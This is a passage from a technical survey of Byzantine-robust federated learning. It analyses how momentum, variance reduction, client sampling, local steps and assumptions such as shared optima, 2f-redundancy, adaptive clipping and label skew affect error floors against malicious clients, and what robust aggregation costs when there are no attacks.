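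The constant c, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the pull. An update that already points along r stays unchanged. With c = 1, an update at right angles to r is replaced by a vector of the same length along r.

DRAG computes r from past updates, which attackers could corrupt, so BR-DRAG computes it from the vetted data instead. This lets BR-DRAG relax the usual limit on the share of attackers, but its guarantees aren't comparable with those of NNM or bucketing because those methods use only the clients' messages. Like other methods that use trusted data, BR-DRAG can suppress useful information from honest clients whose data the vetted set doesn't represent.

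## What do momentum, local training and client sampling change?

Bucketing and NNM average updates from different clients within one round. A client can also average its own gradients, either over many rounds or over several local training steps, and send the result. This reduces random noise in its updates but doesn't make its data more like other clients' data.

### Two reasons why honest clients disagree

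Clients usually compute each gradient on a small random batch of their data, because using all of it in every round would take too long. A phone with 1,000 messages might use 32 of them, and a different 32 would give a different gradient. The variance of these batch gradients around the client's full gradient is at most σ². The full gradients also differ from one client to the next, with variance at most G².

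Suppose four honest clients have full gradients of −2, 0, 2 and 4, which have an average of 1 and a variance of 5, and each client's update has noise with variance 19. The expected squared distance between an honest update and that average is then 5 + 19 = 24. The noise changes randomly from round to round, but the expected update of the client with a full gradient of 4 is 3 above the average in every round.

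Averaging over time therefore removes the noise and keeps the lasting difference. With worker momentum, each client sends a running average of its gradients:

mₜ = β·mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)·gₜ,

where gₜ is the newest gradient and β is a number between 0 and 1. If β = 0.9, the newest gradient has a weight of 0.1, the one before it 0.09 and the one before that 0.081. Karimireddy and colleagues describe this as averaging over about the last 1/(1 − β) gradients, which is ten for β = 0.9.

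If the noise is independent from round to round and the model barely changes, momentum multiplies the noise variance by (1 − β)/(1 + β), which is 1/19 for β = 0.9. In the example, the expected squared distance falls from 24 to 6. With β = 0.99 it falls to 5.1, but no value of β brings it below 5. A lemma in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* (2026) has the same form, with (1 − β)/(1 + β) multiplying the noise term and no β in the heterogeneity term.

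### Small shifts that add up

Attacks such as ALIE use shifts small enough to be hard to notice within the noise of a single round, but shifts in the same direction add up over training. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that, for any algorithm that ignores which client sent which message in earlier rounds, there is a problem on which such an attack keeps the excess loss at or above a constant times δσ²/μ. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum all have this weakness when they combine plain gradients.

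Momentum makes a constant shift in attackers' updates easier to detect because averaging over rounds shrinks the noise but not the shift. If attackers shift their updates by half a standard deviation of the noise, a momentum coefficient of β = 0.9 reduces that standard deviation to 23% of its original value, so the same shift becomes more than two standard deviations.

In tests on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients and identically distributed data, momentum generally improved all five aggregation rules that Karimireddy and colleagues tried. It helped most against the ALIE and IPM attacks.

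Momentum's memory is a drawback when the set of attackers changes over time. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024) notes that a client's past misbehaviour can still affect its messages after it has become honest. With β = 0.9, one bad gradient from a faulty phone that then recovers still has 35% of its original weight ten rounds later.

### How much error remains with momentum?

In the bounds from Ruan and colleagues, momentum lowers the error floor from the order of κ(σ² + G²)/(1 − κB²) to κG²/(1 − κB²). It therefore helps more when σ² is the larger source of disagreement. Ignoring constants, momentum cuts the floor by 90% if σ² is nine times G², but by only 10% if G² is nine times σ².

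Ruan and colleagues also proved that the σ² part is unavoidable without momentum if κ is all that is known about the rule. In the simplest case, two honest clients have the same loss, μx²/2, and each client's noise is +σ or −σ with equal probability. If both have the same noise, their updates are identical and the rule must return that update. Otherwise the variance of the updates is σ², and a rule with coefficient κ may be wrong by √κ·σ.

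The rule makes this error in half of the rounds. If the error always points in the same direction, it averages ½√κ·σ over all rounds. With small enough steps, training then settles where the true gradient cancels this average error, at a squared gradient norm of κσ²/4.

Momentum removes the σ² part completely only in the limit, as the number of rounds T grows and β approaches 1. With a fixed β, some noise remains. In the theorem, 1 − β shrinks in proportion to the step size, which is proportional to 1/√T. If β is 0.9 for one run, it must therefore be 0.99 for a run 100 times as long.

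Ruan and colleagues tested the two sources of error separately on MNIST, dividing the images among 17 clients and using no attackers. They trained a small neural network under each rule (Krum or MultiKrum, the trimmed mean and the two medians) and used plain averaging with momentum as the baseline.

| Data split | Batch size | Main source of disagreement | Result with momentum (β = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
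| α = 0.1 | 64 | Different data | Almost no improvement; clearly worse than the baseline |
| α = 10 | 1 | Noise | Large improvement; close to the baseline |

The theory predicts this pattern. The first test had no attackers, so the remaining gap comes from the robust rules themselves.

The researchers then combined lopsided data (α = 0.1) with a batch size of 1, and made four of the 17 clients Byzantine. Momentum helped under label flipping, sign flipping and ALIE, but a gap to the baseline remained under all three. They found the same on CIFAR-10 with a larger network, α = 0.5 and a batch size of 4. The CIFAR-10 comparison somewhat favours momentum, because the researchers chose the best result with momentum from five values of β and several step sizes, but varied only the step size without it.

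### Variance reduction

A client can also remove noise by sending the change in its gradient instead of the gradient itself. Gorbunov, Horváth and colleagues (2022), in *Variance Reduction is an Antidote to Byzantine Workers*, developed this idea into a method called Byz-VR-MARINA. In each round, one of two things happens:

- With a small probability p, every honest client computes its gradient on all its data.
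- Otherwise, each honest client takes a small batch and computes how much the gradient on that batch changed when the server last updated the model. It adds this change to the server's previous gradient estimate.

The server then applies a robust rule to the results. Using the same batch for both models cancels most of the noise. If the model hardly moved, the gradient on each example hardly changed, so the choice of examples makes little difference.

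After K rounds, the expected squared gradient is at most a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/K, plus

24cδG²/p,

where cδ measures the error of the aggregation rule, much as κ does. The bound has no σ² term, but the G² term remains, as it does with momentum.

Dividing by p can make this floor much higher than the lower limit of order δG². Suppose each client has 1,000 examples and uses batches of 32. For full gradients to take about as much computation overall as the small batches, p should be about 0.032, which makes the guaranteed floor about 31 times as high as with p = 1.

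The main experiment tested only the removal of noise, because every client had access to the whole dataset and G was therefore zero. Four honest clients and one Byzantine client trained a logistic regression model. Byz-VR-MARINA's error shrank by a roughly constant factor each round, and no competing method converged as fast. Neural networks may benefit less. *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada, 2025) cites earlier evidence that variance-reduction methods of this kind perform poorly in deep learning.

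### Rounds with too many attackers

The methods so far assume that every client takes part in every round. A system with millions of phones usually samples a small group each time, and attackers can form a majority of that group even if they are a minority overall.

Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, studied this problem with 150 clients, 30 of them Byzantine, over 500 rounds. If the server samples ten clients, the probability that at least five are Byzantine is

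Σ C(30, j)·C(120, 10 − j) / C(150, 10), summed over j = 5 to 10,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b clients from a. This comes to 2.8%, or about one round in 36. No robust rule has a guarantee in such a round, and a single one can ruin the model. The next table gives the same calculation for larger samples.

| Clients sampled | Chance that half or more are Byzantine in one round | Chance of at least one such round in 500 |
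|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.8% | over 99.9999% |
| 20 | 0.11% | 43% |
| 30 | 0.003% | 1.3% |

In the experiment, the clients trained an image classifier on FEMNIST, and the server used NNM and the trimmed mean. Training failed when the server sampled fewer than 30 clients, which fits these probabilities.

Allouah and colleagues also give a general condition. Let S be the sample size, q the number of attackers that the rule is set to tolerate, and r the accepted risk that some round contains more than q. Unless the server samples everyone, it is enough that q/S lies between δ and ½ and that

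S ≥ ln(T/r) / D(q/S, δ),

where D(a, b) = a·ln(a/b) + (1 − a)·ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)) measures how far apart two fractions are. A suitable q exists whenever S is at least ln(4T/r)/D(½, δ), rounded up, plus 2. For 20% attackers, 500 rounds and a 1% risk, this gives 57 clients. The formula is cautious, since the exact probabilities show that little more than 30 would do. But it does not depend on the total number of clients, so 57 would also be enough for a million phones.

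Sampling more clients than this lowers the error floor, but with the same 20% of attackers, the order of the error stops improving at 186 clients.

A small sample raises the floor because the rule must tolerate the worst round rather than the average one. In another experiment with 15 attackers among 150 clients, the researchers sampled 26 clients per round and set the rule to tolerate 11 attackers. The smallest κ possible for any rule, f/(n − 2f), is 0.125 for 15 attackers in 150 but 2.75 for 11 in 26. Part of this increase comes from the cautious formula. An exact calculation shows that tolerating nine attackers would keep the risk below 1%, which would lower the smallest κ to 1.125.

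### Keeping an honest majority with small samples

Sampling also makes momentum less useful. If a server samples 100 of a million phones per round, each phone takes part about once in 10,000 rounds, so its old gradients were computed on a much earlier version of the model. Allouah and colleagues therefore use plain gradients, which leaves a noise term in their error floor.

*Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once* (Malinovsky, Richtárik and colleagues, 2023) extended Byz-VR-MARINA to small samples of clients. In most rounds, the sampled clients send changes in their gradients, and the server scales down any change that exceeds a limit proportional to how far the model has just moved. Honest clients' gradients change little when the model moves little, so a suitable limit mostly affects false updates. This also limits the harm from a round in which every sampled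 client is Byzantine.

The method still occasionally needs a round of full gradients from a larger group of clients. Allouah and colleagues point out that its floor is again proportional to G²/p, which can be very large when clients have a lot of data.

Otsuka and colleagues keep an honest majority by storing every client's latest momentum on the server. Their method, DeMoA, applies the robust rule to all n stored vectors, including those of clients absent from the current round. If each client takes part with probability ρ, the stored vector for client i changes as follows:

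- if the client takes part: mᵢ ← (1 − aρ)·mᵢ + a·gᵢ
- if it is absent: mᵢ ← (1 − aρ)·mᵢ

Here a is the weight of a new gradient, written as 1 − β earlier. With a = ρ = 0.1, an absent client's vector shrinks by 1% per round. The Byzantine fraction among the stored vectors is always δ, and the error floor stays on the order of cδG² no matter how few clients take part.

The researchers trained on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients, five of them Byzantine. An average of 2.5 clients took part in each round, so attackers outnumbered honest participants in about one round in 13, which made the setting very hard for standard methods. Standard methods with centered clipping collapsed in the first pass through the data, while DeMoA trained stably and had the best final accuracy in most tests. The sample-size condition from Allouah and colleagues would have required all 25 clients to take part.

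DeMoA's proof covers far fewer attackers than the experiments included. In an example from Otsuka and colleagues with c = 10 and B = 0, the guarantee requires the fraction of attackers, δ, to be below 1/(600(1 − ρ)). For ρ = 0.1, that means fewer than one client in 540, compared with one in five in the tests. DeMoA also performed poorly with some aggregation rules. Storage is another obstacle, since a model with ten million parameters takes about 40 megabytes per client, or 40 terabytes for a million clients.

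### Several local steps per round

A client that rarely takes part can still reduce noise by taking K local training steps in the round it joins and sending the total change in its parameters.

Local steps let honest clients' models drift apart. Suppose one client has the loss x²/2 and another has 9(x − 1)²/2. Their average loss is lowest at x = 0.9, which is closer to the second client's optimum because its loss is steeper. If both clients take one small step per round, the averaged model converges to 0.9. If both train until they reach their own optimum, they return 0 and 1, and the average is 0.5. The model is then wrong even without an attacker, and the distance between honest updates makes malicious ones harder to detect.

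Allouah and colleagues limit the drift by requiring a local step size of at most 1/(16LK), where L is the largest curvature of any honest client's loss. The product of the local step size and the server's step size must also be at most 1/(36LK). If clients take ten times as many steps, each step may be only a tenth as long, so they move no further from the server's model than before. Their combined update is then close to an average of K gradients, and the error floor is at most

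165κ(σ²/K + 6G²).

Like momentum, taking more local steps reduces the noise term but not the heterogeneity term. Client drift adds a separate error, which disappears as training continues if the step size is suitably small. An earlier analysis by Data and Diggavi gave a less favourable result, an error floor that grows in proportion to the number of local steps, K.

In experiments on FEMNIST and CIFAR-10, Allouah and colleagues varied the number of local steps, K, from 5 to 35 and made the local step size proportional to 1/K. Accuracy under the stronger attacks rose with K. Clients with K = 35 computed seven times as many gradients per round as those with K = 5, so taking more local steps saves communication but not computation.

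Other methods correct the drift directly, but attackers can interfere with the correction. SCAFFOLD, which was designed for training without attackers, has clients share correction terms, and Otsuka and colleagues warn that Byzantine clients could corrupt these terms. Byzantine clients could also corrupt DRAG's reference direction unless the server has trusted data. Without attackers, DRAG reduces drift. In attack-free tests reported in *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, its lead over plain averaging grew as the clients' data became more heterogeneous.

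## When can the error floor be avoided?

Momentum and local steps do not remove the part of the error floor that comes from differences in the clients' data. But the lower bounds on this part describe only the worst group of clients with a given G and B, so researchers have looked for extra assumptions that exclude the hardest groups. The assumptions below concern the honest clients' data or the starting model, and they do not limit what attackers can send.

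### When one model fits every client

If one model fits every honest client's data perfectly, every honest gradient is zero at that model. G can then be zero, which leaves only the B² term in (G,B)-gradient dissimilarity.

The clients' losses may still differ in steepness. Suppose four honest clients have parabolic losses with the same lowest point and curvatures of 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.2. At distance 1 from the optimum, their gradients equal these four numbers, and a fifth, Byzantine client can move the median only between 0.9 and 1.1. At distance 0.01, that range shrinks to between 0.009 and 0.011. The median gradient always has the correct sign, so training reaches the exact optimum.

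This works because the median's error shrinks along with the honest gradients. Centered clipping with a fixed radius does not have this property. With a radius of τ = 0.5 and five clients, one attacker can still shift the result by 0.1 when every honest gradient is zero.

Karimireddy and colleagues prove the general result as Theorem IV of their bucketing paper. It covers any rule whose expected squared error is at most cδ times the expected squared distance between two honest updates, without needing to know that distance. If G = 0 and B² < 1/(60cδ), training with worker momentum for T rounds brings the average squared gradient down to the order of

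(1/(1 − 60cδB²)) · (σ·√(LF₀(cδ + 1/n)/T) + LF₀/T),

where F₀ is the excess loss at the start. Both terms shrink to zero as T grows, so no floor remains. The condition is strict, however. With c = 1 and one Byzantine client in ten, B² must be below 0.17.

Some limit on B is necessary even when all honest clients share an optimum. Suppose 20 hospitals train a model in which one parameter θ measures the effect of a rarely used drug. Five honest hospitals prescribe the drug, and their losses are lowest at θ = z. Ten honest hospitals never prescribe it, so their losses don't depend on θ. Five Byzantine hospitals invent data that make their losses lowest at θ = 0. Setting θ = z minimizes the loss of all fifteen honest hospitals, so G = 0, but B² = 2, as in the earlier example with five attackers among 20 clients. The error can again be arbitrarily large, because the server cannot distinguish the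 five Byzantine hospitals from the five that prescribe the drug, and z can be any distance from 0.

If h honest clients have data that bear on a parameter and the other honest clients' data do not, the condition f/n < 1/(2 + B²) simplifies to f < h, meaning there must be fewer attackers than honest clients with relevant data.

Karimireddy and colleagues argue that large neural networks usually have a shared optimum, because they have enough parameters to fit all the training data. In an experiment on MNIST with Byzantine clients, wider networks had a lower training loss and a lower measured B². These results support the trend but not the theorem's threshold for B², which is 0.11 for three Byzantine clients in 20 even if c = 1.

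A server cannot confirm that a shared optimum exists, because it cannot identify which losses come from honest clients. A larger model also doesn't help when clients contradict each other. If two hospitals give the same X-ray different diagnoses, no model fits both. A model that fits all the honest training data may still do badly on new data, and these bounds do not cover that error.

### When any large enough group of clients is sufficient

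In the drug example, the ten indifferent hospitals cannot find the optimum without the other five. The 2f-redundancy condition described earlier rules out such cases by requiring any n − 2f honest clients to have the same optimum as the whole honest group. Liu and colleagues cite a proof by Gupta and Vaidya, who introduced the condition, that it is necessary and sufficient for exact recovery.

A line-fitting example shows why. Five clients fit the model y = a + bx, and each has one data point, which the server can work out from the client's loss function. The four honest clients have (0, 1), (1, 3), (2, 5) and (3, 7), which all lie on y = 1 + 2x. The fifth client, which is Byzantine, claims to have (4, 0).

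The server looks for four points on a common line. The four honest points form one such group. Any other group of four contains three honest points, which already determine the line, so the false point can be included only if it lies on the true line, where it doesn't change the result. The server therefore finds the right answer without identifying the attacker.

With two Byzantine clients out of five, the method fails. Suppose the honest points are (0, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 5), and the attackers report (3, 1) and (4, 1). Three points lie on y = 1 + 2x, but three also lie on y = 1, because the honest point (0, 1) is on both lines. Here n − 2f is 1, and one point is not enough to determine a line.

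For convex losses, redundancy and a shared optimum imply each other under certain conditions. If there is at least one possible attacker, redundancy implies a shared optimum, where every honest client's gradient is zero. A shared optimum implies redundancy whenever f/n is below 1/(2 + B²). If redundancy failed, some n − 2f honest clients would have a combined gradient of zero at a point where the combined gradient of all honest clients was not zero, and the variance would be larger than B² allows.

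Researchers disagree about how often real data meet the condition. According to *A Survey on Fault-tolerance in Distributed Optimization and Machine Learning*, Gupta and Vaidya hold that redundancy "occurs naturally" in many applications, including networks of sensors that observe the same object. *Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Federated Local SGD under 2f-Redundancy* (2021) adds that clients' data may differ as long as n − 2f honest clients have enough information to solve the problem. Liu and colleagues accept that engineers can create redundancy by design, but warn that noise makes it hard to achieve. If each y-value above had a small measurement error, no four points would lie exactly on a line. The server would have to accept approximate fits, and an attacker could exploit that tolerance.

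Redundancy is also easier to design in a data centre, where an engineer can copy examples to several machines. Hospitals that joined a federated system to keep their records private can't copy them to one another.

### When training starts from a good model

The breakdown proof places two possible optima arbitrarily far apart, which requires honest gradients to be arbitrarily large somewhere. If the honest gradients are moderate at the starting model and the server never takes a very long step, training may never reach the regions the proof relies on.

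Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Gradient Clipping for Robust Federated Learning*, use this idea in a method called adaptive robust clipping (ARC). Before applying a robust rule, the server takes three steps:

1. It sorts the n gradients by length.
2. It computes k = ⌊2(f/n)(n − f)⌋.
3. It shortens the k longest gradients to the length of the next longest, without changing their directions.

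With 20 clients and f = 3, k is 5, so the server shortens the five longest gradients to the length of the sixth longest. In the first section's example with −9, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.2, k is 1 and the −9 becomes −1.2. Since k is at least f, at least one of the k + 1 longest gradients is honest, so after clipping no gradient is longer than the longest honest one. The paper proves that the robust rule's output never exceeds that length.

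A fixed clipping length doesn't work as well. If all honest clients send 10 and the server clips every update to 2, the result is wrong even though the honest clients agree, so no finite κ exists. ARC avoids this problem and raises a rule's coefficient from κ to at most κ + 2f/(n − 2f), which is never more than 3κ.

The improved guarantee assumes that every honest gradient at the starting model has length at most some ζ. *Boosting Robustness by Clipping Gradients in Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, explains that ARC effectively replaces (G,B)-gradient dissimilarity with a single bound, G + Bρ, where ρ is proportional to ζ. The breakdown point then no longer depends on B and returns to one half. An error floor remains, but it no longer grows without limit as f/n approaches 1/(2 + B²).

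The theorem compares this floor with the old lower bound. For any υ between 0 and 1, ARC with NNM and a standard rule achieves an error of at most υ times the old bound if f/n is close enough to the old breakdown point. The relative gap must be no larger than υ/Ψ, with

Ψ = 640 · (1 + 1/B²)² · (1 + B²ρ²/G²).

This range is extremely narrow. For B² = 2, Ψ is at least 1,440 even with a perfect start, and the range contains no whole number of attackers unless there are more than 1,440 clients. Allouah and colleagues acknowledge that in small systems the theorem covers at most one value of f.

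The measured gains are much broader. The next table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 with one Byzantine client out of 17, under the most damaging of five attacks. Every result in the table uses NNM before the robust rule. Without attackers, plain averaging reached 76.5% at α = 0.2 and 70% at α = 0.075.

| Rule | α = 0.2, no clipping | α = 0.2, ARC | α = 0.075, no clipping | α = 0.075, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
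| Trimmed mean | 51.6% | 67.8% | 40.7% | 60.5% |
| Geometric median | 41.2% | 67.0% | 16.0% | 60.0% |

On MNIST, with ten honest clients and one attacker, ARC raised the worst-case accuracy of both rules from below 65% to just below 98% at α = 0.1. When client data differed less (α = 0.5), ARC had little effect until there were about five attackers. These are the highest accuracies reached during training, not the final ones.

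The theorem can't explain gains this large in such small systems, but another test supports the idea behind it. Allouah and colleagues multiplied the standard starting parameters by factors from 1 to 5. ARC's advantage shrank noticeably once the factor reached 4. At 5, accuracy was about 10% with or without ARC, and training failed even when there were no attackers.

The server can partly check the assumption. It chooses the starting model, and the length of the longest gradient it receives in the first round is an upper limit on ζ, although an attacker can inflate that limit. The server still doesn't know G and B, which the theorem also uses.

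### When clients differ only in their mix of classes

A server that knows how honest clients differ can reject updates that don't fit the pattern. *BOBA* (Bao and He, 2022) studies label skew, in which clients have different proportions of each class but the examples within a class come from the same distribution everywhere. If a client's examples are half cats and half dogs, its expected gradient is then halfway between the cat gradient and the dog gradient.

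With three classes, all expected honest gradients lie in a triangle whose corners are the three class gradients, even if the model has millions of parameters. With c classes they lie in a simplex, the equivalent shape with c corners and c − 1 dimensions. BOBA uses this in two stages:

1. The server finds a flat surface of c − 1 dimensions that lies close to n − f of the gradients, and projects every gradient onto it. This removes any part of a false update that points away from the surface.
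2. The server computes one gradient per class from a few examples of its own. It uses these corners to work out each client's apparent class proportions, rejects clients with a strongly negative proportion, and averages the rest.

For example, the server rejects a projected update that corresponds to 190% cats, −60% dogs and −30% birds. Sampling noise can make an honest client's proportions slightly negative, so Bao and He set the cut-off at −50% in their tests.

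BOBA's result is provably within a distance of order ε + δD of the true honest average, where ε measures sampling noise and D is the largest distance from any honest client's expected gradient to the average. With enough data, ε disappears, leaving a squared error of at most order δ²D². If all honest clients are about equally far from the average, D is close to G, and with 10% attackers this bound is about a tenth of the general limit of δG². If the differences come from a small group of outliers no larger than the group of attackers, G² is only about δD², and BOBA's bound is no better than the general limit.

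Some error is unavoidable because attackers can claim a plausible mix of classes. Suppose ten digits are equally common among honest clients, and attackers who make up 10% of all clients behave as if they had only sevens. The apparent share of sevens rises from 10% to 19%.

The tests used 100 honest and 15 Byzantine clients for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 160 honest and 54 Byzantine clients for AG-News, a set of news articles. The server had 20 or 30 examples per class. The table compares BOBA with MultiKrum, which had the highest worst-case accuracy of the ten alternatives on all three datasets.

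| Dataset | Plain average, no attack | Server's data only | MultiKrum, worst attack | BOBA, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90.7% | 82.4% | 89.2% | 90.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 70.2% | 23.4% | 54.8% | 68.2% |
| AG-News | 88.3% | 81.2% | 77.0% | 87.9% |

The three attacks were large random vectors, a reversed and enlarged average, and ALIE. None was designed to stay inside the simplex, where BOBA can't detect an attack. The proof gives little assurance against such an attack at these settings. With ten classes and a cut-off of −50%, it bounds the attackers' effect at 12δ times the largest distance from a class gradient to the average, where δ is the attackers' share of clients. For 15 attackers among 115 clients, the bound is about 1.6 times that distance.

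Label skew plausibly describes a dataset that researchers have divided by class, but it fits hospital data less well because the same disease may look different on different X-ray machines. Bao and He note that their geometry also applies to other kinds of mixture, but the server would then need examples of every component.

### When differences shrink during training

G and B are fixed numbers, while the actual variance of the honest gradients changes as the model improves. Toso and colleagues calculate this variance for linear regression instead of assuming a limit on it. In every round, each client draws τ new examples. The variance, averaged over the rounds, is at most of the order of

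Γ + ω²·Q + (a noise term proportional to 1/τ),

where Γ is the average squared distance between honest clients' true parameters, Q is the average squared gradient of the honest loss, and ω² shrinks in proportion to 1/τ, ignoring logarithms.

The number ω² plays the role of B², so clients can reduce B by using more data. Suppose each client's inputs are 0 or √2 with equal probability. The steepness of a client's loss depends on its average squared input. This average is 0 or 2 for a single example, but usually between 0.8 and 1.2 for 100 examples, so large batches make the clients' losses almost equally steep.

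The requirement κB² < 1 then becomes a minimum batch size that grows with κ. For any fixed κ, a large enough batch removes the lower breakdown point, but the error floor of order κΓ remains. Toso and colleagues prove a similar result for nonlinear regression under further conditions on the model and its loss.

The linear result assumes that every client's inputs are uncorrelated and have been rescaled to the same variance. This removes differences in steepness that more data would not reduce, such as those between hospitals with larger and smaller measurements. Clients also need new examples in every round. With 500 rounds and batches of 100, each would need 50,000 examples, far more than the phone's 1,000 messages. Toso and colleagues leave the reuse of a fixed dataset to future work.

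### Do the assumptions hold for clients with rare data?

The clients that are hardest to tell from attackers are also the most likely to break these assumptions. Redundancy requires that the optimum stay the same after the loss of any f honest clients, so in the drug example, a shared optimum helps only if more than f honest hospitals prescribe the drug. BOBA similarly requires that any n − 2f honest clients together represent every class, so each class must be present at more than f honest clients. If a system must tolerate three attackers and only two of its members are children's hospitals, none of these conditions protects information found only in those two hospitals' data.

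ARC doesn't set a minimum number of clients per kind of data, but its clipping may reduce the influence of rare data. With 20 clients and three attackers, the server clips the five longest gradients, so at least two of them are honest. Late in training, long honest gradients are likely to come from clients whose data the model still fits badly.

Karimireddy and colleagues respond to the general worry about strong assumptions by noting that very large models are common. This makes it more likely that some model also suits the rare clients, but the server still has to find it from gradients that attackers can outnumber. Allouah and colleagues answer more practically that ARC does not depend on its favourable assumption. If the starting model is bad, the robust rule keeps its original worst-case guarantee with a coefficient at most three times as large. The two children's hospitals are then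 still subject to the error floor, and their guarantee may be up to three times weaker than without clipping.

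## What does robust aggregation cost when attacks are weak or absent?

The guarantees in the previous sections all hold against f attackers who do as much harm as they can. A real system may go for months without an attack, or its only bad clients may be a few phones with mislabelled photos. The server has to choose its aggregation rule in advance, and in these cases a robust rule can do more damage than the bad clients would have done.

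### The error when every client is honest

Let f̂ be the number of attackers that the server prepares for, which may differ from the actual number f. Yang, Shi and Li (2025) proved in *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning* that the more attackers a rule can withstand, the larger its worst-case error when there are none. If a rule has a finite robustness coefficient κ for f̂ attackers, its squared error without attackers can be at least f̂/(n − f̂) times the variance of the updates.

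Suppose 18 of 20 clients send 0, two send 1, and the server uses a rule designed to tolerate two attackers. If the two that sent 1 are attackers, all the honest clients agree on 0, so the rule must return 0. It also returns 0 if all 20 clients are honest, although their average is then 0.1. The squared error is 0.01, which is 0.11 times the variance of 0.09. A rule designed to tolerate eight attackers must also return 0 when 12 clients send 0 and eight send 1. If everyone is honest, the average is then 0.4 and the squared error is 0.16, which is 0.67 times the variance of 0.24.

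The trimmed mean reaches this minimum exactly, according to results by Yang and colleagues listed in Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*. With 20 clients and no attackers, the coefficient is 0.82 for the coordinate-wise median and 1 for the geometric median. Neither median has a setting for f̂, so the coefficient is the same whether an operator expects one attacker or nine.

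The error persists through training, as in the earlier example where the median ignored ten of 21 honest clients. If the clients' losses are equally steep parabolas with their lowest points at the zeros and ones, a rule that withstands eight attackers trains the model to 0, while the optimum for all 20 clients is 0.4. Yang and colleagues proved tight lower bounds that show the same tension for gradient descent with a robust rule.

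Part of this added error comes from the definition of κ. In the earlier example with nine clients at 0 and one at 10, a rule with a finite κ must output 0, although 0.5 is the best compromise. A rule that outputs 0.5 has no finite κ, because it makes an error even when all the honest clients agree. A server that uses such a rule can therefore reduce the error when there is no attack, but it makes a small error whenever the unusual client is an attacker.

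Chen and colleagues measured how much the trimmed mean reduces performance on CIFAR-10 with 16 honest clients and no attack. The trimmed mean is the plain average when f̂ = 0 and the coordinate-wise median when f̂ = 7.

| Attackers prepared for (f̂) | α = 0.1 | α = 1 | α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6% | 78.8% | 80.2% |
| 1 | 62.3% | 77.3% | 79.5% |
| 2 | 53.0% | 77.1% | 79.6% |
| 4 | 48.5% | 76.8% | 77.9% |
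| 7 | 43.4% | 75.0% | 77.9% |

When clients' data are very similar, preparing for seven attackers (f̂ = 7) lowers accuracy by about two percentage points. When the data are very lopsided, the loss is 22 points, more than half of which appears by f̂ = 2. The worst-case coefficient, by contrast, is only 0.14 at f̂ = 2 and rises to 0.78 at f̂ = 7. The theory therefore predicts the direction of the effect and its dependence on heterogeneity better than it predicts how much accuracy falls with each increase in f̂.

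### Guessing the number of attackers

A server that uses the trimmed mean has to guess f, and if it guesses too low, attackers can shift the result as far as they like. Suppose four of 20 clients are attackers who all send a huge number U, and the server trims only three values from each end. One U remains among the 14 values that the server averages, which shifts the result by about U/14. Chen and colleagues prove that training can then diverge from any starting model and with any constant step size. The two medians withstand any minority of attackers without requiring the server to guess f.

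Guessing too high has a limited cost. Chen and colleagues show that a rule that prepares for f̂ attackers but faces only f has a coefficient of at least

f̂/(n − f − f̂).

The proof again uses zeros and ones. Let n − f̂ clients send 0 and f̂ send 1, so the rule must return 0. Suppose f of the clients that sent 0 are the actual attackers. The honest clients then have average f̂/(n − f) and variance f̂(n − f − f̂)/(n − f)². Dividing the squared average by the variance gives the bound. With f = 0 it becomes the bound from Yang and colleagues, and with f̂ = f it becomes the familiar f/(n − 2f).

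With two attackers among 20 clients, the minimum is 0.13 if the server prepares for two, 0.5 if it prepares for six and 1 if it prepares for nine. A matching limit on training error holds for any constant step size and any number of local steps, except for badly chosen settings under which the model never moves.

Chen and colleagues also prove that Krum after nearest-neighbor mixing has a coefficient of at most 84 times this minimum. This bound establishes the order of the error but gives little indication of its size. For a correct guess of two attackers among 20 clients, the proved limit on the coefficient is 10.5, compared with 0.84 for the plain trimmed mean.

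In a second set of runs, four of the 16 clients sent large random vectors.

| Attackers prepared for (f̂) | α = 0.1 | α = 1 | α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 10.1% | 10.0% |
| 3 | 11.5% | 24.0% | 25.7% |
| 4 | 54.6% | 74.2% | 75.8% |
| 7 | 43.7% | 72.5% | 74.0% |

The server lost 43 to 50 points when it prepared for one attacker too few, but at most 11 when it prepared for three too many. Random vectors this large probably exaggerate the difference, because a single one left untrimmed can wreck the model. A subtle attack such as ALIE would do less harm when the server trims slightly too few vectors, and more when it trims the right number.

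With f̂ = 4 and α = 0.1, the model was more accurate with four attackers (54.6%) than with none (48.5%). A likely reason is that the rule trims some of the attackers' extreme values in place of honest ones. The two runs also divide the data differently, since only twelve clients are honest in the run with attackers.

These figures allow a rough calculation for a server that doesn't know f. Suppose there are either four attackers or none, and the server can use either the plain average or the robust rule with f̂ = 4. At α = 0.1, the plain average has the higher expected accuracy if the chance of an attack is below about 28%. At α = 10, the threshold is only about 3%, because the robust rule loses so little accuracy when there is no attack. An operator may still prefer the robust rule below these thresholds, since a model with 10% accuracy is useless and one with 48% may not be. The plain average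 may also attract attackers, because they need only one client to ruin it.

Some methods, such as Momentum Screening by Murata, Niwa and colleagues, have settings that don't depend on the number of attackers, so they need no guess. Momentum Screening's error is of the order of δ²ζ², where ζ is the largest distance from any honest client's gradient to the honest average, so the error disappears when δ = 0. This doesn't contradict the lower bounds on κ, because a guarantee in terms of ζ allows some error in rounds where the honest clients happen to agree, while a finite κ allows none. With 10% attackers, δ²ζ² is smaller than the usual δG² if the honest client farthest from the average is less than about three times as far from it as is typical. If that client is farther away, the usual guarantee is better.

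### Attackers who can only change labels

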